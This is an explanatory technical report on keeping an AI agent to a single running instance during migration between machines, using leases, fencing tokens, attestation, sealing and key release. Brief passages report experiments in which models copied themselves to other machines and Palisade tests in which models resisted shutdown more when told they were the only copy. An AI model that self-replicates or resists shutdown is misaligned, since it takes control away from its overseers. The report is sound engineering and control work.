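# Keeping an AI system to one running instance: handover, keys, attestation and proof of destruction

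## What it means for an AI system to exist only once

An AI system consists of files and the programs that run from them. The files can be stored on many disks, and any number of machines can run the programs at the same time. This does not matter to most users of AI, but it can matter with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions over days or months. Some agents hold account passwords, signing keys or the right to act for a company. If such an agent is moved to a new machine while the old copy keeps running, both copies can spend from the same account, and each copy's records show only its own payments.

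Engineers have several ways to prevent an AI agent from being duplicated. Some are protocols for handing the agent over from one machine to the next, some concern the agent's keys, and some rely on processors that shield a program from the machine's owner. Others are procedures for showing that a machine has erased its memory, for destroying disks, and for putting data into quantum states that nobody can copy. These methods establish different things. One may show that only one instance of the agent is running (an instance is a single execution, with its own memory and state), another that only one instance can act in the agent's name, and a few aim to show that no other copy exists, which is a much larger claim.

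The example used throughout is an agent that runs on machine A and has to move to machine B in another data centre. Its model has 70 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training produced. They take up 140 GB at two bytes each, or 35 GB at four bits each. A 10-gigabit link can send the full weights from A to B in just under two minutes and the compressed ones in about half a minute. The agent also holds one private key, which it uses to sign payments. Such a key is typically 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper.

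### What there is to copy

It is not obvious which of these files is the agent. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) identify three components that persist: an identity record, a private memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. In their view, the model, the software that calls it, the host machine and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent can all be replaced. They tested this on an agent already in use by changing its reasoning software from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. The hashes of its identity and memory, its code revision and the identifiers of 22 past tasks all stayed the same. By this definition, the 140 GB of weights in the example, nearly all of the data, do not determine which agent it is, though a company that licenses out the weights would consider them the essential part.

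The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user's partner in conversation is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory thread, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. The way providers run their services gives this view some support. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a provider keeps the same weights on many servers and sends each new message to whichever is free, so one conversation can pass between chips in several data centres. "One instance" therefore cannot mean one chip, or even one machine. The same article lists what someone copying an agent could choose to copy: the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far.

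Five parts of an AI system matter here, and copying has different consequences for them. The weights and code rarely change, so a copy from last month works as well as one from today. Memory and conversation state change all the time, so an old copy still runs but is out of date. Secret keys are tiny, and anyone who has a copy can do everything the keys allow.

Conversation state and keys also exist in the working memory of a running process, which a copy may or may not include. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, call a copy "live" if it includes the running memory and "non-live" if it includes only the code and the stored state. A live copy of a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, usually starts with a snapshot, a file that records everything in its memory. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*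 (2021) notes that a snapshot therefore puts the contents of working memory into storage, including secrets that a programmer had taken care never to write to disk.

### Restarting, moving and forking

People speak loosely of "resuming" or "forking" an agent. Zhao and Zhao distinguish seven operations, listed below as they apply to the A-to-B case. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state.

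| Operation | What changes | In the example | Instances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process starts again in the same environment | The program crashes on A and A starts it again | One |
| Resume | A session or a queued task reopens | The agent takes up a half-finished batch of invoices | One |
| Migrate | The model, its software, the host or a chat account | The agent stops on A and continues on B | One, if A has really stopped |
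| Evolve | The code, through its version history | The agent gets a new payment tool | One |
| Identity update | The identity record, under its own rules | The owner renames the agent | One |
| Replicate | The same checkpoint runs more than once at the same time | A and B both run from Monday's state | Two or more |
| Descend or fork | A separately governed agent begins, with its own identity and private state | B starts a new agent under a new name | Two different agents |

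For a pure migration the authors give exact conditions. If v_I, v_M and v_B stand for the versions of identity, memory and body, then from time t to t+1

v_I(t+1) = v_I(t), v_B(t+1) = v_B(t), v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1),

where ≤ means that the later memory is a traceable continuation of the earlier one. These conditions compare one successor with its predecessor. Two successors can each satisfy all of them, which is why Zhao and Zhao add a separate requirement about who has the authority to continue.

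In their table, a fork is a deliberate act that creates a new agent. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar operation in software for running agents that extend themselves. The new agent receives the transcript up to a chosen point, and permissions no wider than those of the source. Engineers also use "fork" more broadly, for any split in which two instances continue from the same state and their histories diverge. This report uses the broader meaning from here on, so the replicas on A and B have forked as soon as one makes a payment that the other does not.

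A rollback restarts an instance from an old state as if it were the latest. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes copying state, transferring the right to write to it and restoring old content. Software that treats all three as "load checkpoint" can silently fork an agent or reactivate an obsolete credential. If the owner cuts the agent's spending limit on Tuesday and a technician restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, the old limit returns too, unless the software keeps permissions separate from content. He and Yu's design does this by restoring the contents from the checkpoint but applying current permissions. No design can take back payments already made. Similarly, *L3M*'s rewind restores the files that the agent changed but does not undo web requests already sent.

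### Why a name in the files does not help

A serial number cannot show that an agent exists only once. Programmers typically use a UUID, a 128-bit number meant never to occur twice, but Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies the agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same UUID. Questioning the copies doesn't tell them apart either, because two copies with identical memories give the same answers about who they are.

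Each copy can draw a fresh random number when it starts normally, but this may fail when copies start from a snapshot, because the snapshot includes the state of the random number generator. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that virtual machines cloned from one snapshot may begin with identical generator states, in which case they would draw the same number. Hardware random numbers can fix this in the operating system, but generators inside application libraries may remain vulnerable.

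Better random numbers would let an observer tell the instance on A from the instance on B, but they wouldn't establish which one is entitled to pay. That requires something outside the copied data, such as a registry (a party or group of machines that records which instance is current) or a chip with a secret that never leaves it.

### Three guarantees

*Single execution* is the guarantee that at most one instance runs among the machines taking part in a protocol. *Single authority* is the guarantee that at most one instance can sign, spend or log in as the agent, however many copies run. *No other copy* is the claim that no usable copy of the weights or state remains anywhere else.

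A protocol can keep just one instance running among its own machines while a copy elsewhere is still able to act. Suppose the instance on machine A shuts down properly, its successor starts on machine B, and the registry lists B. A month earlier, a routine backup copied the agent's directory, including the payment key, and somebody now restores that backup on machine C. Only one instance is running among the machines in the protocol, as promised, but the instance on C can still sign payments. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their rule covers "cooperating" executions and doesn't extend to a detached copy with working credentials. To stop such a copy, the owner has to revoke the credentials, or the service that receives them has to refuse them.

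Suppose B generates a new payment key inside protected hardware, and the bank cancels the old one. Single authority now holds, but the other two guarantees may be false. A's disk still has the 140 GB and the agent's memories, so anyone with the disk can read them and run the model. A might even be running now, producing payment orders that the bank rejects.

The third claim doesn't quite imply the first two, although it sounds as if it should. If the only stored copy is on B, B's operator can still start two processes from it, and both will read the same key. A thief who copied only the 32-byte key can spend the agent's money without running any AI system.

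The condition that no other copy exists also differs from the rest in what could count as evidence for it. Suppose that in one case A held the only copy and has erased it, and that in a second case someone had also copied the files last week to a disk now lying in a drawer. Every message that A sends after the erasure can be identical in both cases, because nothing on A depends on that disk. A verifier who has only those messages cannot tell the cases apart. A complete log on A might help, but it covers only copies made from A, not copies made from those copies. Protected hardware can make A's messages more believable, but it does not extend them to things that A has no contact with. Because the claim is about the whole world, no message from one machine can prove it, although a single surviving copy is enough to refute it.

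An agent's history can support the claim that it exists only once. If its state has always been inside hardware that never releases it in readable form, there is reason to believe that no copy got out, but this reasoning is only as reliable as the hardware and the record. If a developer has published the weights for download, the claim is false for the weights from the start, and only the memory, state and keys are worth protecting.

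Single authority requires much less. The bank receives every payment order, so it can enforce the rule alone, without knowing how many copies of the agent exist.

### Who wants this, and who wants the opposite

Owners of accounts and money need single authority. Briongos and colleagues give the example of an attacker who returns a payment application to an earlier balance and spends the same coins again. Arbel and colleagues propose writing something close to single authority into law. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AIs run. Its acts would have legal effect only if they carried a digital certificate, so checking whether an act was valid would not require counting the copies behind the company.

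A company that licenses its weights for one deployment wants single execution while the licence runs and no other copy to remain once it ends. Operators who must be able to stop a system have a harder problem, because switching off one instance achieves little if another is running elsewhere. Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines have made this problem less hypothetical. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires their developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the system consists of millions of instances and launches its own subagents.

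Regulators and courts want to know which AI did the damage and which human is responsible for it. Arbel and colleagues think the law should treat copies that pursue one shared goal as a single agent, however many there are, because punishing only one of them deters nothing. This seems right for deterrence, but it doesn't help a bank that receives valid payment orders from two copies decide which to carry out.

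Keeping only one copy conflicts with the ordinary need for spares. An agent with one copy on one disk ends when the disk fails, and a popular service needs many replicas to answer its users in reasonable time. Developers may also want to keep old models. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its models, in part because of safety risks from models that act to avoid shutdown. There is a little evidence that being the only copy makes those risks worse. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted it more often. This result should not carry much weight, because it comes from one wording tried on models now more than a year old.

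Most owners can accept a compromise in which they keep encrypted backups that contain no working key but give up the claim that no other copy exists.

### Hashes, protected hardware, attestation, sealing and counters

The methods in later sections use a few tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing any byte of the file changes the hash. B can hash the 140 GB on arrival and compare the result with A's. If the two match, the files are the same. Every exact copy has the same hash, so a hash cannot show how many copies exist. A *digital signature* is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It shows that someone with the private key signed the message, but if two instances hold that key, it does not show which of them signed.

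A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes the two common kinds. One, such as Intel's SGX, protects selected parts of an application, and the protected process is called an *enclave*. The other, the *confidential virtual machine*, protects an entire operating system and its applications, so existing software can run in it without being rewritten.

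*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD builds the second kind. The processor detects tampering and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines, never obtains. The customer still has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, and trust whoever houses the computer not to attack the chip physically. The program also isn't guaranteed to keep running, because the operator can switch it off at any time. The paper lists pausing, snapshotting and migrating the virtual machine among the powers of a hostile hypervisor.

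*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about which code it has loaded. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) breaks the usual exchange into four steps: a verifier generates a random challenge, the verifier sends it to the device, the device computes a proof of its local state that includes the challenge, and the verifier checks the proof. The challenge, or *nonce*, prevents a compromised device from replaying a proof it recorded before it was compromised.

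In AMD's design, a separate security processor on the chip hashes the virtual machine page by page as it loads, in a chain:

d(i+1) = SHA-384( d(i), hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions )

where d(i) is the running value after i pages and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value depends on every byte and on the order of loading. The security processor puts it into a report of about one kilobyte and signs the report with a key specific to that chip, which AMD's certificates vouch for. The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own. In the example, B could place there a hash of the verifier's nonce together with its new public payment key, and the bank would then know that the key belongs to the code it expects.

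Three limits of attestation matter for the move from A to B. An attestation report describes the machine at launch, so it can't show whether anyone has broken into it since. It also leaves out whatever the machine loads after starting up, which would normally include the 140 GB of weights on disk, unless the measured code checks their hash. Finally, two virtual machines that start from the same image have the same measurement, so a verifier can tell that the right code runs on B but not whether it also runs on A.

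*Sealing* means encrypting stored data under a key that only specific code on a specific machine can obtain. In SGX, the processor derives this key from the chip and from the identity of the enclave or its developer. If someone copies a sealed file from machine A to machine B, B cannot open it. This protects the payment key if the disk is stolen, but a legitimate migration must transfer the secret another way. Briongos and colleagues point out that all enclaves with the same code on A obtain the same sealing key, which attackers who control the machine can exploit.

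An agent can be rolled back by restarting it from an old sealed file. A *monotonic counter*, which can only go up, prevents this. Each time the agent saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. At the next start, it compares the two values and refuses the file if its value is lower than the counter's. The counter does not by itself stop a clone, a second instance started from the same code and stored state, because both instances can open the latest file and find the correct value.

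*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, combines these parts and does address clones. The virtual machine generates a new pair of sealing keys at every start and includes the public key in its attestation report. The user checks the report, then seals the disk key and the settings for a counter service to that public key. A machine that has rebooted or migrated has a new sealing key and must repeat the whole procedure. The counter service, which the user set up beforehand, rejects cloned or restored copies.

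## Handing over between machines without running twice

Suppose first that everyone involved in the move from A to B is honest. Both machines run the software their owner installed, and nobody wants a second instance. The machines can still crash, and the network between them can delay or lose any message. (A hostile operator could also copy files on purpose, and stopping that takes the protected hardware and counter services treated later.)

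Even between honest machines, a handover can fail in two ways. If A stops and then sends B a message to start, the network may lose the message, or B may crash while loading the weights, and no instance is left. If A keeps running until B confirms that it has started, the network may lose the confirmation, and two instances run. A time limit on A's wait doesn't solve the problem. If A receives no confirmation within a minute, B may have failed to start, or it may be running behind a broken link. A should run only if B failed to start, but it can't tell whether that happened.

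Zhao and Zhao's protocol stops the agent on machine A before starting it on machine B. A refuses new work, finishes or cancels what it has begun, and raises an *authority epoch*, a number that marks earlier permissions as out of date. It then saves a checkpoint. B checks the hashes and versions, obtains its own credentials, loads the state and takes the next epoch before it resumes the tasks. If B fails during the handover, A may restart only after a human operator has decided that no instance is active on B. In a supervised test, seven agents moved to another installation and back, and all fourteen installations that they left refused to run afterwards. The test did not include a crash during a payment or any other outside action, and Zhao and Zhao say that theirs is not an automatic commit protocol between hosts.

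### Why more confirmations do not help

A longer exchange of confirmations would not remove the need for that person, and an old story from computer science explains why. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The other sends back an acknowledgement, but now needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

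In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack, by induction on the number delivered before it. If none is delivered, the second general has heard of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible. They then assume that k messages are not enough but that some plan works with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other one must attack even if the last message is lost. That message was therefore unnecessary and k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

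In the handover, the "attack" is the switch, in which A stops for good and B starts. A should stop only if B will start, and B should start only if A will stop, so the proof applies. *Common knowledge revisited* states that if the generals do not attack when no messages arrive, any correct protocol guarantees that they never attack. A handover protocol that ruled out both zero and two running instances in every case would therefore have to leave the agent on A forever.

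Sending a message several times makes it less likely that every copy is lost. If the network loses one message in a hundred, independently each time, ten copies are all lost about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But losses are often not independent, since a single fault such as a cut cable can lose all ten.

### What the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result implies

The generals' problem comes from lost messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, showed that machines can't be guaranteed to reach agreement even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. In their setting, a message can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the machines have no synchronised clocks and cannot use timeouts, and one machine may stop without notice. The others then can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.

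The task is *consensus*. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, which here could stand for "A stays current" and "B takes over". All the machines that decide must make the same decision, and both outcomes must be possible. The theorem is that no protocol for this task can guarantee a decision if even one machine may stop.

The proof constructs an endless run in which every message arrives but the machines never decide. The run begins in a state that leaves both outcomes open, and at least one such state must exist. From any open state, and for any message still on its way, some order of events delivers that message and leads to another open state. Repeating this step for each waiting message in turn produces the endless run.

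The theorem by Fischer and colleagues rules out a guarantee that a group of machines will always reach a decision about which instance is current. It still allows protocols that never produce two conflicting decisions but may stall when the timing is bad. Fischer and colleagues write that such problems may be solvable in practice, given realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as deciding with probability 1. The theorem assumes that machines have no clocks or timeouts, so it does not cover systems that use them.

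Engineers therefore can't promise exactly one instance at all times. A crash would break that promise anyway, because when A crashes, no instance runs until something notices. Engineers can instead promise that at most one instance runs, however long the delays and whichever machines crash, and that an instance eventually restarts once enough machines and links are working again. When both can't hold at once, the restart has to wait. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, since a late payment usually costs less than a double one, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that watches for fires.

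### Leases and the clocks they depend on

The usual way to keep the first promise without waiting forever is a *lease*, which is permission to act that expires after a set time unless renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for workstations that keep local copies of files from a server. During a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or its link has failed, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

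A registry can do the same with the agent. It grants A a lease of 60 seconds, which A requests to renew about every 20 seconds, and A must stop acting if the lease runs out. If A stops renewing, the registry waits until the lease must have ended and then grants one to B. In a planned move, A gives up the lease early so that B can start at once. If the network loses A's message, B only has to wait for the lease to run out. Leases avoid the generals' problem because the registry can tell from the elapsed time that A's lease has ended, without relying on a message to arrive.

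The registry's wait has to allow for errors in both clocks. Let L be the length of the lease, and suppose that each clock runs at between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times the true rate. A starts counting when it sends its request and stops acting when its clock has counted L. If A's clock is as slow as allowed, this takes

L / (1 − ρ)

true seconds. The registry starts counting when it grants the lease, which is never before A sent the request. If the registry's clock is as fast as allowed, it counts 1 + ρ seconds in each true second. To be sure that A has stopped, it must wait until its own clock has counted

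W ≥ L (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

For L = 60 seconds and ρ = 0.0001, a clock error of up to 8.6 seconds a day, W is about 60.012 seconds, which leaves a safety margin of 12 milliseconds. The moment from which A starts counting matters far more. If A counted from when the reply arrived, and the reply took five seconds, A could go on acting for almost five seconds after the registry had given the lease to B.

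Only a slow clock at the holder or a fast one at the registry is dangerous. The opposite errors make A stop too soon or B wait too long. Gray and Cheriton point out that the clocks need not show the same time, as long as their drift has a known bound. A clock that someone can reset has no such bound. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, criticised Redis, a data store, for timing its leases by the system clock, which can jump by minutes when an administrator or a time server corrects it. A clock that only measures elapsed time is safer, although some stop while the machine is suspended.

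A registry that loses its lease records in a crash could grant a second lease before the first expires. Gray and Cheriton's remedy is to store only the length of the longest lease the registry ever grants and, after a restart, to wait that long before granting a new one.

A shorter lease L shortens the gap after a crash, but brief network faults will stop a healthy agent more often. Renewal traffic is hardly a concern. Even on the busy file server that Gray and Cheriton studied, total load with a ten-second lease was only 4.5 percent higher than with a lease that never expires, and one agent renewing every 20 seconds adds almost no load.

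### The payment that arrives too late

The formula prevents the two leases from overlapping, but an action A started under its lease can still take effect after the lease ends. Suppose A's renewal requests have been lost and the following happens.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A requests a lease, and the registry grants it |
| 58 s | A checks the lease, finds two seconds left and prepares to pay an invoice |
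| 58 s | The operating system suspends A's program before the payment order goes out |
| Just after 60 s | The registry grants a lease to B |
| 90 s | B pays the invoice |
| 180 s | A's program continues from the same line and sends its payment order |

A did check its lease, and a second check just before sending wouldn't help, because the program can pause between that check and the sending. Kleppmann lists ordinary causes of such pauses, including slow disks and programs stopping to free up memory, sometimes for minutes. Even if the program never pauses, the network can delay a message until after the lease has expired. In one incident at GitHub, the code-hosting site, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, longer than the whole lease in the example.

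Even experienced operators have had programs act on out-of-date checks. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described such a fault in its account of an outage in October 2025. Several programs were applying plans that tell customers' computers where to find a database service. One program correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the last, then ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied the plan, another program had installed a much newer one, and the slow program overwrote it.

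A *fencing token* solves this by moving the check to the service that receives the request. The registry issues a higher number each time it grants the lease to a new holder, and the holder attaches that number to every request. In Kleppmann's example, the old holder has token 33 and the new one has 34. The service records the highest token it has received, so once it has processed a request with 34, it rejects any with 33, no matter what A's clock shows.

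If A's late order reaches the bank before B has contacted it, the highest token the bank has received is still 33, so the bank will pay. B should therefore present its token to the bank before doing anything else, and only then read the list of past payments. Any order from A that arrived before B's token will be in that list, and the bank will refuse any that arrives later.

Each token protects only the services that check it. If the agent also sends email, rents computers and posts in a chat channel, the stale instance on A can still do all three. Zhao and Zhao use epochs in much the same way and acknowledge that, although their own software rejects a stale process, Slack and Telegram don't check the epoch. Most outside services have no field for such a number. An owner can put a gateway in front of them that checks tokens and alone holds the passwords, but then the agent depends on the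 gateway, and the gateway must not forward B's requests while one of A's is still on its way.

Some payment services offer a weaker protection called an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once. Zhao and Zhao record one before each outside action. If A and B both try to pay invoice 812 under the same label, the bank pays once. The label doesn't help when the two instances have decided on different actions, such as ordering the same goods from different suppliers.

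### A registry that survives the loss of a machine

So far the registry has been a single machine, and when it fails, no leases can be renewed. Adding a second registry machine is worse if each can grant leases alone. When the link between them breaks, one may renew A's lease while the other grants a lease to B. This is called *split-brain*.

The standard answer is to use an odd number of machines and require a majority for every grant. With five machines, a grant needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, since 3 + 3 is more than 5, and that machine won't vote for B while A's lease is running. In general, 2f + 1 machines can keep working after losing f of them. If a network fault splits the five into three and two, only the group of three can still grant leases. If it splits them into two, two and one, no group can, and the agent stops when its lease runs out.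 The theorem of Fischer and colleagues makes this stall unavoidable. The same paper also shows that the machines always reach a decision if a strict majority are alive at the start and none dies along the way.

The argument fails if the shared machine loses the record of its vote. Kleppmann gives an example using Redlock, a scheme in which a client takes a lease from a majority of five Redis servers. A client obtains votes from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lease expires there early. A second client collects votes from servers 3, 4 and 5, and both clients now hold a majority. The same thing happens if server 3 crashes before writing its vote to disk and restarts immediately.

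Redlock's designer, who writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day that he had wanted to move people away from relying on a single Redis server, or on one with a standby. Kleppmann granted him some good points but did not change his conclusion. Kleppmann seems right on the question that matters for a payment agent, because Redlock issues no rising number that could serve as a fencing token. Kleppmann recommends consensus algorithms such as Paxos and Raft, which use clocks only to decide when to stop waiting, so bad timing can slow them down but cannot make them grant the same lock twice.

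A system whose registry is built on such an algorithm still needs tokens, because an old request can be crossing the network even when the registry is right about who holds the lease. etcd is a store often used for this purpose, and its developers include a demonstration in which a client acts on an expired lease. They explain that leases depend on the physical clocks of both the service and its clients, so the storage itself has to check the token.

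### Switching off the old machine

If the services can't check tokens, the owner can instead make sure A is off. Many servers have a separate controller that can cut the power even when the operating system has frozen, and a cloud provider can stop a virtual machine on request. The registry orders A's power off, waits for the controller to confirm, and only then lets B start. Administrators of database clusters have long used this method, which they call STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". The method doesn't depend on A's clock or cooperation, and B may not have to wait for the lease to end.

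The registry needs confirmation that A is off, but the network may lose that message too. Switching off is safe to repeat, so the registry can resend the order until it gets an answer. If the fault that cut off A also cut off its power controller, the registry must again wait or send a technician. In a two-machine cluster without a majority rule, each machine may treat the other as failed and switch it off. Switching A off also destroys any unsaved data, and it can't recall a payment order A has already sent. Many servers restart their programs when power returns, so A must get a new lease from the registry before it acts.

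### Running several instances on purpose

With all of these methods, the agent will sometimes be unavailable. Shade Agents, the NEAR blockchain's framework for agents that hold and trade digital assets, takes the opposite approach. NEAR's *Security Considerations* recommends running several identical agents with different providers or on different hardware, so that the service continues if one fails. All of them respond to every trigger, so the developer has to make sure that together they act only once on each.

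NEAR's *Shade Agents* describes a design in which each instance runs in a TEE and has its own temporary key and account. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, stores the hash of the approved code. A new instance sends the contract an attestation, and the contract registers the instance if the hash matches. The registered instances jointly control another key, which signs the transactions, so losing one TEE does not lose that key.

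NEAR gives the example of an agent that swaps one currency, SOL, for another, NEAR, when public attention to SOL rises. If two instances were running, both would notice the rise and propose the swap. NEAR advises developers to write a rule into the contract that lets only one agent perform the action at a time. The contract can enforce this rule because the blockchain puts all requests into a single order. The contract serves the same purpose as a majority-run registry, but the action also has to go through it, so a stale request can't bypass it.

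The next step brings back the choice between risking no swap and risking two. NEAR warns that a signed transaction may fail or never be sent. If the contract counts the swap as done once it has signed, a failed transaction means no swap. If it signs again because it has received no result, both transactions may go through. NEAR suggests allowing a new signature after a failure but not after a success, so the contract must find out which occurred. On blockchains such as Ethereum, a replacement can be signed with the same number as the original without risking a second payment, because the chain carries out only one transaction with a given number from each account.

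Maintenance of the framework ended after 19 April 2026, according to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, although the code remains open source. The developers had warned that the framework had not had a formal audit. The design is still a useful comparison.

If the owner allows only one instance, nobody pays invoices after A crashes until the lease has run out and B has loaded the agent. With a 60-second lease, this takes about a minute if B already has the weights, and nearly three if it must first fetch 140 GB over the 10-gigabit link. Storing the weights on B in advance gives B no authority to pay, but it creates a second copy, which a company that licenses the weights to the owner may forbid. The owner also loses any work A had not saved.

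An owner who runs three instances gives up single execution and pays for three sets of hardware. Single authority applies only to actions that pass through the filter, so emails and calls to other services still go out three times. The filter must also detect duplicate requests, which is harder with language models than with ordinary software because identical instances can respond differently to the same trigger. One might propose selling 100 SOL and another 103. To treat both as responses to one event, the contract should compare the event's identifier and ignore the amounts.

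The instances' memories are harder to keep consistent. If each of the three saves its own reasoning and conversations, their memories diverge within minutes, even if the contract blocks every duplicate payment. This does little harm to a trading rule that starts afresh from public prices each time. The instances of an agent that negotiates with suppliers over several months would have to share one memory, and an instance would need to hold a lease to write to it.

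## Tying the agent's authority to one key

Fencing tokens work only with services that check them, and most services don't. But almost any service that moves money checks a signature or a password. If only one instance has the agent's signing key, only that instance can pay, and the bank doesn't need to know about leases or registries. A 32-byte key is also easier to keep track of than every machine on which somebody might have started the agent.

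Keys can control who runs the agent as well as who acts for it. If the owner stores the weights only in encrypted form, a machine can't start the agent without the decryption key, so whoever hands out that key decides which machine can run the agent.

The owner can cancel a key's authority to sign but not its ability to decrypt. A signature has to convince somebody, so the owner can ask the bank to stop accepting a signing key. Decryption involves nobody else, so a machine that has the encrypted file and its key can still open the file after the owner announces that the key is no longer valid.

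### Releasing the key to the weights

The owner encrypts the 140 GB of weights under a random 32-byte *data key*, then encrypts, or *wraps*, the data key under another key that never leaves a key service. Engineers call this envelope encryption. The encrypted weights can sit on any disk, and changing the service's key means rewrapping only the 32-byte data key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing language models, gives each weight matrix its own data key and lets a remote key broker supply the keys under the terms of a licence, so someone who copies the whole file can't load the model without those keys.

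To start the agent on B, the machines go through these steps:

1. B starts the approved code in a TEE and generates a temporary key pair there.
2. The key service sends B a nonce. B's hardware signs an attestation report that includes the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key.
3. The service checks the report against the manufacturer's certificates and the list of approved code.
4. The service looks in the registry and refuses if another instance is the current holder.
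5. The service records B as the holder. Only then does it encrypt the data key to B's temporary public key and send it.
6. B decrypts the data key inside the TEE, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them there.

Machines running the same code have the same measurement but different temporary keys, so the service can address just one of them. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for testing a secret model inside a TEE, relies on this. The protected program generates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. The developer then encrypts the model to that key, so a second copy of the program can't decrypt it.

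Existing key services generally perform step 3 but not step 4. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for running protected programs under Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over many machines. Its key broker checks that the virtual machine's code and firmware are acceptable, that the program matches a signed list, and that this combination may receive the requested key. A hundred machines can pass all three checks at once. That suits a service with many replicas, but an owner who wants one instance has to add the registry check. The default mode of C8s has a natural place for it, because the broker passes each request to a service that the customer runs, and that service can refuse.

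The registry check also makes the key service harder to build. C8s runs two copies of its broker, which don't communicate with each other. Both reach the same decision because it depends only on the attestation report and the signed list. Once the decision also depends on which instance already has the key, one copy could release the key to A while the other releases it to B. This is the same split-brain problem as before, and a majority vote solves it here too.

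In step 5, the service should record B before sending it the key. If it sent the key first and crashed before recording B, the next applicant would also get the key. If the network loses the reply, B can ask again, and the service can safely resend the key, encrypted to the same temporary public key. But if B has rebooted, its temporary key is gone. The service then receives a request with a new temporary key from the same chip, and the attestation report can't show whether an earlier instance on that chip is still running.

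*Tessera* (2026), a design for small accelerators outside data centres, does without a registry. Each chip has a private key in its fuses that no software can read. The developer picks a model key k and encrypts it, with a hash H of the permitted application, to the chip's public key:

blob = RSA-OAEP( chip's public key, k and H ).

No other chip can open the blob, but the developer can always make a second blob for a second chip, and every move to a new chip requires a new blob. The formula also doesn't limit how many instances run on the same chip.

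In any design, the registry records who received the key, which may differ from who has it now. If B's code passes the key on, the entry still lists only B.

### Whether the accelerator is protected as well

Steps 1 to 6 bring the data key safely into the processor's protected memory, but the model runs on a GPU. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, point out that confidential virtual machines protect only the processor's memory, so the hypervisor can still read GPU memory, including the weights. They therefore added confidential GPUs to their system, which they built with AMD processors and Nvidia's H100.

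According to Asad and colleagues, the H100 and later Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that shields the GPU's memory from the host and encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. The GPU can attest that this mode is on. The mode works only with a processor that supports confidential computing, and the processor remains the anchor for attestation.

A key service should therefore require evidence from the GPU as well as the processor before it releases the data key. If it requires only the processor's evidence, B's operator can wait until B has decrypted the weights and then copy all 140 GB out of the GPU, along with the working state of any conversation in progress. The payment key would remain safe because it never has to leave the processor's memory, so B would still be the only instance with authority to pay, but it would no longer be the only copy.

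Neither system defends against physical tampering. Asad and colleagues cite attacks from 2024 and 2025 that used it successfully, some of which let an attacker forge attestations.

### Replacing the keys when the agent moves

B should generate its own signing key inside its TEE instead of receiving A's, and include the public key in its attestation report. The bank then replaces A's public key with B's in a single operation, so it never accepts both at once.

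An agent with accounts at ten services has to make the change ten times. Until the last change is made, A may still be able to act at some services while B acts at others, so A should stop before the first change. That is easy if A cooperates, but otherwise A may be able to keep acting at each service until the change is made there.

| What A kept | What A can still do | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
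| Decrypted weights | Run the model | Switching A off or erasing its memory |
| Old data key | Decrypt any old file or backup, or give the key to others | Nothing, while those files exist |
| Old signing key | Sign new payment orders | The bank rejecting the old public key |
| Orders signed before the move | Send them later | The bank checking the key's status on arrival |
| Open sessions and access tokens | Use accounts without the password | The service ending the sessions |

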